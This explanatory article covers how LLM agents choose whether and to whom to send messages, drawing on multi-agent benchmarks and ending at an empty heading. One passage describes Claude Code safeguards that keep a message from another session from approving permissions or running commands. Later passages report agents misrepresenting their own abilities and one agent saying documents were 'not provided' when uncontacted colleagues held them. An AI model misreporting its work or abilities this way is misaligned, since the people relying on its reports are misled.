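# Routing among communicating language-model agents: loopback, unicast, multicast, broadcast and termination

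## What routing means when language models send each other messages

A multi-agent system is a program in which several AI agents work on one task and send each other text. Routing means deciding, after each step of work, whether an agent sends a message, to whom, and in what order. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings, uses the word in almost the same sense. Its definition covers whether to send a message and which teammate receives it, but not the agent's other actions.

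An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with its own instructions, context and tools. A language model on its own takes in text, produces more text and stops, but the loop lets it carry out a job. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a goal in words, thinks by writing out a plan, acts through a tool, looks at the result and repeats the cycle. A tool is a function that the program runs at the model's request, such as a lookup in a stock database. The model requests it by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, and the program adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

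That text is the agent's context, which is everything the model can read when it takes its next step. It includes the instructions, the task, the agent's own earlier output, the results of its tools and any messages from other agents. Its length is measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Every model has a maximum context length. Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent has only its context to work from, so even two agents that run on the same model and the same computer have no information about each other's work until text passes between them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new teammate in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt that the lead agent writes for it, but none of the lead's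 conversation.

All the choices that follow use the same example, in which a customer asks a company's order agent, "can this order ship by Friday?" The order agent can message five other agents, which handle stock, transport, customs, finance and legal matters. The stock agent can look up whether the goods are on the shelf, and in which warehouse. The transport agent has the timetable of lorries leaving each warehouse. The customs, finance and legal agents have no relevant information, though the order agent may not be able to tell this in advance. The question to the transport agent depends on the stock agent's reply, because the transport agent can't look up a collection without the location of the goods and the time they will be packed. In this example, a request is 200 tokens long and a reply is 300, so each question and its answer use 500 tokens of message text.

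### One message, step by step

To ask stock a question, the order agent's model has to produce a recipient and a text. In most systems it calls a tool such as `send_message` and fills in "stock" and the question. It can instead write a pattern in ordinary prose, similar to the @-mention in a chat program. Langroid's *Message Routing in Multi-Agent Systems*, a manual page for a framework for building such systems, covers both methods. If the model writes "TO[Stock]:" and then its question, the program removes the prefix and sends the rest to stock. Langroid recommends the tool call because a model can trigger the pattern by accident. For example, an order agent that quotes an old exchange in its notes might send the quotation. In Claude Code, the @-mention is for the human user, who can type it to pick the recipient while the model writes the message.

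Many systems attach more to a message than a name and text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal format with a sender, a receiver, an identifier for the conversation, a pointer to the message being answered, and a type such as "request", "inform" or "failure". KQML, a language for software agents from the early 1990s, had an extensible set of such types, including "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave messages a formal structure, with fields for sender, receiver and content, so that agents from different builders could understand one another.

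Next the program checks whether the sender may write to that recipient. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) presents a test in which every agent holds an encrypted message and some other agent holds the means to decode it, so no agent can finish without writing to another. The sending tool returns an error if the recipient is not one of the sender's permitted contacts. Microsoft's Agent Framework makes this mistake less likely by giving each agent a separate handoff tool for every agent to which the developer allows it to pass control (Microsoft, *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern*, 2026). An agent without a tool for reaching the legal agent cannot hand over to it, whatever its prompt contains.

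Permission can also depend on the receiver. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes three outcomes when a message arrives at another of the user's sessions. The program delivers it, holds it back (the user can then approve it or change the settings to let it through), or drops it. The program refuses a message before it arrives if it is too long or follows a rapid burst of messages to the same session.

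If the message passes, the program adds its text to the recipient's context. Most interfaces to language models provide for two parties, a user and an assistant, and another agent is neither. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), an experiment on pairs of agents, uses the simplest solution, which is to put the other agent's words in the user's place. It adds the prefix "[other agent]:" so that the model can tell them from the real user's. In *POIROT* (2026), where agents investigate which of them caused a failure, the program keeps one shared record of all messages. It gives each agent only the exchanges that agent took part in, and labels the agent's own messages as coming from an AI and its peers' messages as coming from a human. So the stock agent may find the order agent's question where its human user's instructions normally go.

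Some designs require the recipient to open its messages. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, new messages normally appear in the recipient's prompt at the start of a turn, under the sender's name. In one variant, the agent gets only a notice that a message has arrived and has to call a second tool to read it.

Last, the recipient takes its turn. The program runs the stock agent's model on the enlarged context, and the reply goes back by the same steps. When this happens depends on the system. Kostromin and colleagues use rounds. In each round, agents read their waiting messages and act, and a message sent in one round can be read in the next. Our example therefore takes at least five rounds. The order agent writes to stock in the first, stock replies in the second, the order agent writes to transport in the third, transport replies in the fourth, and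 the customer gets an answer in the fifth. In Claude Code, which has no rounds, a busy recipient reads the message between two tool calls, and the program starts a new turn for an idle one.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives its agents one command that sends a message and lets the sender continue, and another that makes the sender wait for a reply. The order agent would use the second command for stock, since it can do little about transport until the reply comes. If a message arrives while the recipient is generating a response, the system cancels the action at the end of that response and gives the recipient a new turn with the message in view.

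### The five moves

After the stock agent replies, the order agent must choose again whether to keep working alone, message one other agent, several or all of them, or stop. The names for these options come mostly from computer networking, where they describe how many machines should receive a packet, a small block of data with a destination address.

*Loopback* means that the agent addresses its next message to itself, so it goes on working without consulting anyone. On a computer network, a packet sent to the loopback address comes back to the machine that sent it. An agent rarely needs to send a message for this, since its loop runs again with the latest output in the context. Claude Code even rejects a message that an agent addresses to its own session. The order agent uses loopback when it works out from the customer's contract whether "by Friday" includes Friday afternoon.

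A *unicast* message goes to exactly one other agent, as when the order agent asks the stock agent where the goods are. A *multicast* message goes to a chosen group of more than one agent but not all. The order agent could send its question to both stock and transport, for example, though transport couldn't answer it yet. A *broadcast* message goes to every other agent, including customs, finance and legal. The main objection to broadcast appears in an early internet standard, *Broadcasting Internet Datagrams* (Mogul, 1984), which warned that a broadcast makes work for every machine that hears it and advised against indiscriminate use. A later standard, *IP Version 6 Addressing Architecture* (Hinden, 2006), defines addresses for unicast, multicast and anycast, which is delivery to the nearest member of a group. An agent system that asks "whichever customs agent is free" does something like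 anycast, but the message is unicast once the program has picked the agent.

*Termination* is the decision that no further message will follow, from one agent or from the whole system. The closest networking equivalent is closing a connection, which doesn't involve addresses. Some systems use a separate signal for termination. Langroid, for example, has separate tools for declaring a task done and for passing control to another participant. In Microsoft's handoff pattern, an agent ends the exchange by finishing its turn without calling a handoff tool. In *Allen* (2025), another framework, a sender that needs no answer marks its message "no reply required", and the other agent reads it and closes the conversation.

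Grouping the choices into five moves is a convenience, and published systems divide them differently. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which no agent has an overview. An agent that receives a request can reject it, return a result from one of its own tools, forward the request to one or more contacts, or submit a final answer. An agent forwards a request when it can't answer it itself. Among the five moves, forwarding is a unicast or a multicast by an agent that did not ask the original question.

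Software and papers use the word "broadcast" loosely. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription*, from the documentation of its AutoGen framework, calls every one-to-many message a broadcast. The sender publishes to a topic, and the program delivers a copy to each agent that subscribes to it. If only the coder and the reviewer subscribe to "coding", a message to that topic is a multicast. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has agents "broadcast" to their permitted contacts, and the strategy that Cheng and colleagues call Broadcast forwards a request only to an agent's immediate contacts. For Claude Code, a developer's write-up on alexop.dev lists a message type that reaches all teammates at once, whereas Anthropic's own page on agent teams tells users to send one message per recipient. Either method can reach every teammate, but with the second the agent has to compose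 a series of unicasts and can leave somebody out.

### Who may talk, who reads, and which model answers

An agent usually makes routing decisions within limits that somebody else has set. The communication graph shows these limits. Each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents that may write to each other directly. An agent's neighbours are the agents it shares a line with. In the shipping example, the order agent has lines to all five colleagues, so all five moves are open to it. Without a line to transport, it would have to ask stock to forward the question, which would work only if stock had a line to transport.

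Links between agents can be one-way. In Microsoft's shop example, a returns agent can hand a suspicious case to a fraud agent, but the fraud agent can hand nothing back, so the routing stops there. Links can also change over time. In *MASBench*, an agent can write only to teammates within communication range, and the message gets through only if the recipient is still in range one round later. Agents also differ in how much of the graph they see. Kostromin and colleagues show every agent the whole graph, so each can work out the shortest path to the agent it needs, whereas Cheng and colleagues show an agent only its neighbours, so it has to search.

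In *CypherMAS*, the graph sets a minimum number of messages however well the agents route them. An agent whose decoder is *d* steps away needs at least *d* messages to deliver its request and *d* to get the answer back, or 2*d* in all. If 25 agents form a ring and each decoder is as far away as possible, which is 12 steps, the minimum is 24 messages per agent and 600 for the group. If the same agents form a star, with one in the middle connected to the other 24, no two are more than two steps apart and the group's minimum falls to 96. Even with perfect routing, the ring therefore needs about six times as many messages as the star for the same job. The star's disadvantage is that all its traffic goes through one agent.

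Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, offer a wider set of categories, into which both the graph and the decisions fit. Their survey treats communication at two levels. At the level of the system stand its architecture, which decides who can talk to whom; its goals, which may be cooperative, competitive or mixed; and its protocols, the technical rules by which messages travel. They sort architectures into flat ones, where all agents are peers; hierarchical ones, where some direct others; teams of specialists; simulated societies; and hybrids. Inside the system they look at four more things:

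| Category | Question it answers | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | When do agents speak, and in what sequence? | One by one; all at once; all at once with a summarising agent |
| Paradigm | What form does communication take? | Message passing; speech acts, which aim to make the recipient do something; a blackboard, or shared store |
| Object | With whom or what does the agent communicate? | Itself; other agents; its environment; humans |
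| Content | How does the meaning come across? | Explicitly, in language or data; implicitly, through behaviour or changes in the surroundings |

In these terms, routing mostly concerns object and strategy, within the limits set by the architecture. Yan and colleagues' "communication with self" is loopback, and their "message passing" includes both unicast and broadcast.

The blackboard fits the five moves badly. An agent that posts to a shared store picks no recipient, and each of the other agents decides whether to look. Microsoft's handoff pattern is also hard to classify. The order agent could pass control only to the transport agent, but all the agents work from one shared transcript, so whoever acts later can read what went before. Control passes by unicast, but access to the text is much closer to a broadcast. A designer who has to keep the customer's credit history from the transport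 agent has to consider who can read the transcript.

"Routing" can also mean model routing, the choice of which language model should answer a query, for instance a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. This has little to do with messages between agents, though the two can overlap. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that coordinates a pool of different models, and notes that existing controllers are typically one-shot. *AgentGate* (2026) matches a user's query against a list of available agents and their descriptions, then picks an action for another component to carry out. That would get the customer's question to the order agent, but whether the order agent then asks the stock agent, and what it does with the reply, is a separate decision. Running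 all five agents on the same model would not make that decision any easier.

### Where the comparison with networks fails

When language models send each other messages, a message's contents can change as it is passed on, its meaning can depend on which model receives it, and it can affect how later messages are routed. A network router, by contrast, reads the address on a packet, passes the contents on unchanged, and handles the next packet independently.

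The agents that relay messages are language models, and they make mistakes that a router with a correct table wouldn't. In *CypherMAS*, the agents could see the whole map and had a fixed form to fill in for each request, yet many still failed to pass messages on properly. Kostromin and colleagues arranged 25 agents in a chain. Agents running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b sent about 105 messages per run and left about 24 requests without any action. With the much stronger GLM-5.2, no requests went missing, but the agents sent an average of 1,248 messages where 624 would have been enough, and 45% of them were duplicates. That average comes from three runs that varied enormously, so it is weak evidence about GLM-5.2, but it does show that a capable model can deliver nearly every message and still send far too many.

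More importantly, a message becomes part of the text from which the recipient's next thought follows, whereas a packet waits in memory until a program uses it. The message can therefore shift that thought in ways the sender never intended. Yan and colleagues describe messages as speech acts, which can instruct or persuade as well as inform, and say that a recipient may read into a message a goal the sender didn't have. Anthropic gives a related reason for having several agents investigate a software fault independently: once one theory has been proposed, later investigation leans towards it. This is advice from a vendor's manual, not a measurement, though it matches common experience of meetings.

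Several rules in Claude Code address the risk that a message will persuade the receiving model to do something it shouldn't. The program tells the model that the message came from another session, not from the user. Such a message can't approve a pending permission request, and the program treats any command in it as plain text and never executes it. Networks also have to guard against harmful packets, but a well-formed packet can't persuade a router the way a message can persuade a model.

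In the shipping example, the stock agent might reply that the goods are in the northern warehouse and will be packed by four o'clock on Wednesday, but that Friday looks hopeless. The order agent could copy only the place and time into its question to the transport agent, which would then have to check the lorries. If the order agent also copies the remark about Friday, the transport agent may check them less carefully or simply agree.

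## Deciding whether to ask another agent or keep working alone

After each step, the order agent can keep working with what is already in its context or ask another agent. If it keeps working, it may promise the customer a Friday delivery that no lorry can make. If it asks, it uses 500 tokens and waits two rounds for a reply that may only confirm the answer it was about to give. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a rule for such choices, which is to compare the resources a question takes with the value of information, meaning how much better the agent can expect to do once it has the reply.

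### What a reply is worth

To apply the rule, a designer first gives every outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should ask when the expected utility of its best action after the reply, minus that of its best action now, exceeds the cost of asking. The agent can't know in advance which reply will come, so it has to average over all of them:

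value of asking = Σ P(reply) × V(after that reply) − V(now)

Here V stands for the expected utility of the best available action, and P(reply) for the probability of a given reply.

Suppose the order agent is 60% sure that the order can ship by Friday, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its best answer now is "yes", with an expected utility of 0.60. With a perfectly reliable reply it would always score 1, so the reply would raise its expected utility by 0.40.

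Now suppose the reply is right only 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The agent will receive a "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

| Reply | Probability of this reply | Chance that the order can ship, given the reply | Best answer | Chance that this answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.56 | 86% | Yes | 86% |
| "No" | 0.44 | 27% | No | 73% |

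Averaged over the two replies, the agent is now right 80% of the time, so the reply raises its expected score by 0.20. If the penalty for asking is 0.25, the agent should ask for the perfect reply but not for this one. The penalty has to be in the same units as the score, so somebody must decide how many points to deduct for 500 tokens and a two-round delay.

A reply has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the order agent were already 90% sure that the order can ship, a "no" from the same 80%-reliable colleague would lower its estimate only to 69%. It would still answer "yes", so asking would be useless, however little time or compute it took.

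Many systems use a simpler test, in which the agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 90%. This ignores the stakes. Suppose each question deducts 0.10 points. An agent that is 95% sure about an order worth 10 points should ask, because a perfect reply would gain it 0.5 points on average, but under the threshold rule it doesn't. If it is 60% sure about a detail worth 0.1 points, the rule has it ask, even though a perfect reply would gain only 0.04 points. The agent may also ask about things that don't affect its answer. For example, if lorries from either warehouse would arrive by Friday, the order agent doesn't need to know which warehouse has the goods, but it would still ask if its confidence were below 90%.

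In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows the value-of-information rule. The agent questions human users, not other agents, so the cost of a question stands for the user's time and effort. The agent's model writes down a probability for each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it then estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and acts when no question is worth more than its cost. The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the experimenters had tuned the alternatives, including confidence thresholds,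 separately for each condition.

Both losses came when the penalty per question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixed guessing and diagnosis task, the rule scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a plain confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 an agent would get by never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities wouldn't lose this way on average, since it can always decline to ask, so the model probably overestimated the value of its next question. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis, where the stakes were highest.

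One problem with applying the rule to agents instead of users is that the estimate itself uses tokens. Three candidate questions with two possible answers each require six re-estimates of the probabilities, which could easily use more tokens than asking the stock agent. This estimating makes sense when the question would interrupt a person, but between agents a designer may do better to work out the values once, for typical cases, and write the result into the instructions.

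The second problem is that the method looks only one question ahead. If the order agent asks the stock agent which warehouse holds the goods, the reply alone may not change its answer about Friday, in which case the question has a one-step value of zero. But without the location, the transport agent can't look up a lorry. The method can therefore reject the first of two questions that together would determine the answer.

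### Messages against notes in a grid world

*MASBench* directly tests how agents decide whether to message each other. In its grid-world task, four to eight agents have 50 rounds to collect wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses with limited space for each material. Each agent sees only a small square around itself and can send one message per round to one teammate. The score is the agents' result as a percentage of what a planning program achieved with the whole map in view.

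Every variant in the table below lets agents keep notes of what they have seen and heard. In the first, agents send no messages. In the random variant, an agent messages a teammate chosen at random. In the "gate" variant, the agent's model first decides whether a message is needed and then chooses the recipient.

| Model | Notes only: score | Random: score (message tokens) | Gate: score (message tokens) | All tokens spent on deciding and writing: random / gate |
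|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.65 | 53.85 (5,897) | 58.98 (3,916) | 8,674 / 10,016 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.75 | 26.29 (3,081) | 28.64 (1,984) | 3,766 / 3,454 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 50.12 | 54.23 (3,581) | 58.95 (2,527) | 4,059 / 4,086 |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.39 | 53.20 (4,927) | 59.77 (3,548) | 5,650 / 5,342 |

The gate scored 2.35 to 6.57 points higher than random messaging and used 28.0% to 35.6% fewer message tokens. For Qwen-Plus, nearly 5,000 tokens of random messages did not improve the score, while fewer tokens of messages chosen by the gate raised it by more than six points.

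The saving mostly disappears once the tokens the model generates while deciding are included, as in the last column. The gate then uses 15% more tokens than random messaging with GPT-5-nano, about the same number with DeepSeek-v3.2, and 5% to 8% fewer with the other two models. So the reason to use the gate is its better scores. When agents also had to write their messages in fixed fields for position, observations and plans, the gate's total with GPT-5-nano fell from 10,016 tokens to 3,587, and its score rose to 60.71. With Qwen-Plus the total fell by 17%, and with the other two models it hardly changed.

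The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from staying silent. The gate controls both whether a message is sent and who receives it, so it might score better by dropping useless messages, picking better recipients, or both. A gate that chose recipients at random would separate the two effects, but *MASBench* doesn't include one. All four models are small or older, and a stronger model might gain less from a separate decision step if it already sends sensible messages without one.

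Notes alone made a large difference for some models. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 18.59 without notes or messages. Adding notes raised its score by more than 31 points, and gated messages added another 9. Before adding messages, it is worth checking that an agent uses what it has already found out.

A message can also do harm if the recipient trusts it too much. In one game, a teammate told an agent that a nearby warehouse had room for sand. When the agent reached the warehouse, its own view showed no room left, but it blamed a display delay, trusted the message, and tried to unload anyway. The value-of-information calculation doesn't account for this kind of mistake because it assumes that the recipient weighs a reply correctly against everything else it has seen.

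### Facts that nobody asks for

A deeper weakness of the rule is that the agent must estimate the value of a reply from what it already believes. If it doesn't suspect that another agent has relevant information, it will estimate that value as close to zero.

This happened in another *MASBench* task, where two agents, Alice and Bob, had to say which of two fictional writers had won more of certain awards. Alice's texts listed three wins for the first writer and none for the second, while Bob's listed four for the second. Alice named the first writer before Bob had said anything, because its own texts showed no wins for the second. In another version of the task, the first message had to be a question. Alice asked Bob about the second writer's awards and got the answer right.

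Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured this kind of failure in 15 models, using a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. The facts that all members of a group share favour a wrong option, but the facts that each member holds alone point to the right one when combined. Nobody is told which facts are shared. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all have reports of shelter in East Town, well-supplied hotels in West City, and a mudslide on the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also has a report that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another has a report that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two have reports about a supply truck heading for the East Town tunnel and a fire blocking it. The group must combine these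 reports to see that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice.

Across 65 such tasks, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, but that was 31 points below its own result with all the facts. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone didn't reliably predict how well it did in a group.

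Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to consider what others may know but have not yet said. They settle on the option that the shared facts support before the other facts come out. A further test on 18 of the tasks supports this diagnosis. Groups running on GPT-4.1 were right 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion, but 92.6% of the time when the program made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. So the agents could combine the facts well once they had them.

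The value-of-information rule would not have helped these groups. When a correct answer scores 1, an agent using the rule values even a perfect reply at no more than one minus its confidence in its current answer. If the shared facts make the agent 95% sure of the wrong town, it will value asking at no more than 0.05, even though the true value is close to 1.

On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups went from 23.3% to 36.7% when their instructions mentioned that members might have different information, and to 46.7% when the instructions told them to share everything. A fixed procedure helped much more. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models to above 70%. The procedure works because no agent has to judge beforehand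 whether an exchange is worthwhile.

The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share. In ordinary work, the facts that all the agents have will often point to the right answer, so failing to communicate will do less harm. The models tested are also no longer current. Still, a designer who knows that relevant facts are spread among the agents has good reason to make the agents exchange them at the start, however confident they are.

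In the shipping example, the designer knows that the order agent never has stock levels, so its instructions can require it to ask the stock agent before it promises a date. The order agent then needs to use its judgement only for less predictable questions, such as whether a particular order raises a customs problem.

### Finding out whether a colleague is worth asking

The calculation for the 80%-reliable reply also assumed that the order agent knew the 80% figure. In practice, an agent learns how reliable a colleague is by asking it questions, so an early question also shows whether later ones are worth asking.

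Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found that language models are bad at learning which peer to ask. In their simplest experiment, an agent sent each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, after seeing both peers' records so far. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. A sensible strategy is to try both for a while and then favour the better one. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended instead to settle on one peer within the first few questions, and in many runs it was the worse one.

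The same thing happened with real questions. Ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage of text, and only two of the passages were needed for the answer. In each of five rounds, every agent read one peer's response and revised its own. The share of answers that were exactly right rose from 15.0% to 22.6% when agents chose their own peers, and to 27.3% with random peers. The needed passages went to different agents for each question, so sticking with the same peer was a poor strategy.

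Choi and colleagues got 31.3% with a program that chose the peer for each agent. It estimated how much each peer's response would help and added a bonus for peers it had little evidence about. The program learned from the correct answers, which a working system often doesn't have. On a second set of questions, with learning switched off, its lead over the agents' own choices shrank from 8.7 points to 2.5.

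These results depend on the peers being different. In a group of four stronger models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, choosing badly did little harm because almost any peer would do. The program's choices still led to somewhat better final answers on a set of hard science questions, 74.8% against 72.7%. The order agent's colleagues can look up different things, like the agents with separate passages, so it would do worse if it always asked the same one.

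In a last experiment, Qwen2.5-7B again chose between two peers, now right 60% and 40% of the time. Without help, it ended up with the worse peer in half of the runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt included a standard formula that adds a bonus for peers with few trials, and to zero when a calculator worked out the formula and the model only read the scores. Because the model couldn't reliably compute the scores itself, a designer who wants an agent to follow the value-of-information rule should probably also have the program do the arithmetic and ask the model only for the probabilities.

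### When working alone goes in circles

An agent that stays in loopback can also get stuck. If its latest output added nothing useful to the context, the model is likely to repeat its last action. The order agent might look up a delivery date in its own records, find the field empty, and look it up again.

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure with Jev, a fast and cheap model that chooses from a list of possible actions by scoring them, without writing out any reasoning. Jev was tested on three sets of text-based tasks, with a limit of 100 actions per task. On one set, where the task is to find an object using a map, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it didn't repeat itself, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

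Their method, LoopRoute, watches for repetition and brings in a stronger model when it occurs. It works in four steps:

1. The program records a short description of the current state, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying, the facts it has confirmed and the actions open to it. It leaves out the history and the step number, because those change even when the agent is going in circles.
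2. Jev proposes an action, and the program counts how often Jev or the stronger model has already carried out that action in that state.
3. If the count is below two, the action goes ahead. If it has reached two, the program blocks the action and gives control to a language model that can reason about the whole task.
4. The language model takes at most two actions, and then Jev resumes with the results in its context. A new loop triggers a new takeover.

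In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When it proposed to examine the microwave for the third time in the same state, the stronger model stepped in, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34, whereas on its own it had used all 100 steps.

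Averaged over seven stronger models, LoopRoute raised success from 77.6% to 98.6% on household tasks, from 39.0% to 99.1% on the map tasks, and from 54.0% to 84.1% on cooking games. It was also much cheaper than using the stronger model throughout. With GPT-6-Astra, both arrangements solved every household task, but LoopRoute cost about 5 cents per task instead of 46.

Two comparisons help explain the gain. Blocking the repeated action, so that Jev had to choose another, raised success on the map tasks to only 62%. The agent stopped repeating itself but still had no plan. Yu and colleagues also tried calling in the stronger model at random moments, about as often as LoopRoute did. With GLM-5.3 as the stronger model, random calls solved 74% of the map tasks, compared with 99% for LoopRoute. The random takeovers lasted one action and LoopRoute's up to two, so part of the difference may come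 from their length. Even so, repetition seems to be a good sign that an agent needs help, and detecting it requires no estimate of confidence.

Exact matching of states and actions suits games in which the agent picks its actions from a list. An agent that writes its own search queries can keep repeating essentially the same search in slightly different words, and a check for identical actions would miss this. The designer would need a looser test, such as whether the last few steps have added any new fact to the context.

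The stronger model also sees the same context as the one it replaces, so it contributes better reasoning but no new information. This is enough when the answer is in the context or in the environment the agent can explore. If the order agent is looping because the stock level isn't in its records, a stronger model can help only by choosing to message the stock agent. A loop detector for a team of agents should therefore be able to trigger a message to another agent as well as a change of model.

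Some mistakes are not preceded by repetition. With GPT-6-Astra in control throughout, all 100 cooking games succeeded, but 17 failed under LoopRoute. In each of the 17, Jev had done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient, before any loop could appear. The order agent's irreversible action is its promise to the customer. It needs to make that promise only once, so it has to decide whether to ask before making it.

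## Choosing one agent to ask, and in what order to ask several

Once the order agent has decided to ask, it has to choose a recipient. This is easy for a question about stock, because only one colleague can look it up. But suppose the order's record also shows a hold, with no note of who placed it. Finance may have placed it over an unpaid invoice, customs over a missing form, or legal over a contract dispute. Only the agent that placed the hold can explain it, so the order agent has to guess which one to ask first, and which to ask next if that guess is wrong.

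### Descriptions, directories and memory

An agent usually guesses which colleague to ask from short descriptions of their roles, which the developer puts in the agent's instructions or attaches to its messaging tools. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 specialised agents in six departments and gives each agent a separate tool for every colleague it may delegate to. The tasks state a business goal but not the steps, so the agents have to infer which department handles each part.

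When there are too many agents to describe in every prompt, an agent can search a directory by writing a query. The search program returns the agents whose descriptions best match the query's words or meaning. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) tested such searches on 9,759 real agents from public catalogues, including OpenAI's GPT store, and ran candidate agents on each task to see which could do it. Of the first twenty results from one of the best search methods, about one in five could do the task when the query was concrete, and about one in six when it gave only a general goal. Agents with similar descriptions often performed very differently. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) found in simulations that standard searches get much worse as the number of agents grows.

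Most search methods improved when the directory also contained examples of each agent's use. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues also tried sending every candidate a few trial questions before ranking them. They found a small improvement, which they describe as substantial. On a 100-point measure of how well the top five were ranked, three ranking models gained 0.2 to 1.0 points, and GPT-5.2 lost 1.7. Trial questions also use tokens, so they make sense mainly when one agent will send another a lot of work.

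An agent can also use its memory of earlier replies to choose whom to ask. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a system with a "transactive memory", a term from psychology for a group's knowledge of who knows what. The system keeps a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of which combinations of agents worked well, and uses both to assign work. For the order agent, the memory could be a count of who placed past holds. Since agents tend to settle on one colleague after a few questions, a program should probably keep the count or learn the choice through training.

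### Vague and outdated descriptions

*Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) gives an example of a vague description. An employee asks about badge access, which the office management agent handles, but that agent's description doesn't mention badges. The developer can add badges to the description, but other gaps will remain. To cover every possible question, the descriptions would have to contain nearly everything the agents know, which would make the prompt very long and expose private information to the router.

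RopMura, the system in *Talk to Right Specialists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), routes questions using numerical summaries of each agent's documents instead of written descriptions. Each agent answers from its own private collection of documents. The agent converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It then groups similar passages, averages the embeddings in each group, and sends only the averages to a router. The router converts each incoming question in the same way and picks the agents with the closest averages. An agent can keep its averages current by recalculating them when its documents change.

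With 64 agents covering different parts of Wikipedia, the router's first choice held the right page for 57% of questions. One of its first five choices held it for 86%, and one of its first ten for 94%. So even a fairly good method often needs a second or third choice. The method works only for agents whose value lies in their documents, so it can't describe an agent that is good at writing code, for example.

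An accurate description can become wrong over time. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) uses the term "drift" for when an agent's reliability changes, typically because its developer has switched to a new model, but its description stays the same. A crash or a refusal alerts the sender to the problem, but an agent that overestimates its ability may return a fluent answer with no sign of doubt, which gives the sender no reason to try another agent. For example, if finance invents a plausible reason for the hold, the order agent will never ask customs.

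Asking the agents to rate themselves doesn't solve the problem. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agent teams in companies, agents bid to review a contract, but only the legal agent had the documents needed to detect its decisive flaw. When competing, a general-purpose agent described its abilities more assertively in 12 of 30 cases and less assertively in 7. Agents can also underrate themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that told a colleague it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched the page with a typed command.

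The study covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in which agents work for different people or organisations. Agents with a full directory often contacted nobody. The best predictor of contact was whether the task named the documents a colleague held. One agent dismissed its colleagues as "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Another wrote in a legal report that it had not reviewed an expert's report and a spreadsheet because they were "not provided", although colleagues it hadn't contacted held both. Agents also asked colleagues to analyse documents that only the asking agent held. Adding agents to a team often disrupted routing that had worked before.

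A useful description therefore lists the information an agent has, in the terms other agents will use when they need it. The finance agent will probably get more of the right questions if its description is "Payment status, credit limits and payment holds for every order" rather than "finance specialist". The order agent's instructions can also state that a hold may come from finance, customs or legal, so that it doesn't have to work out from the directory which agents to ask.

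### The cheapest order when one agent has the answer

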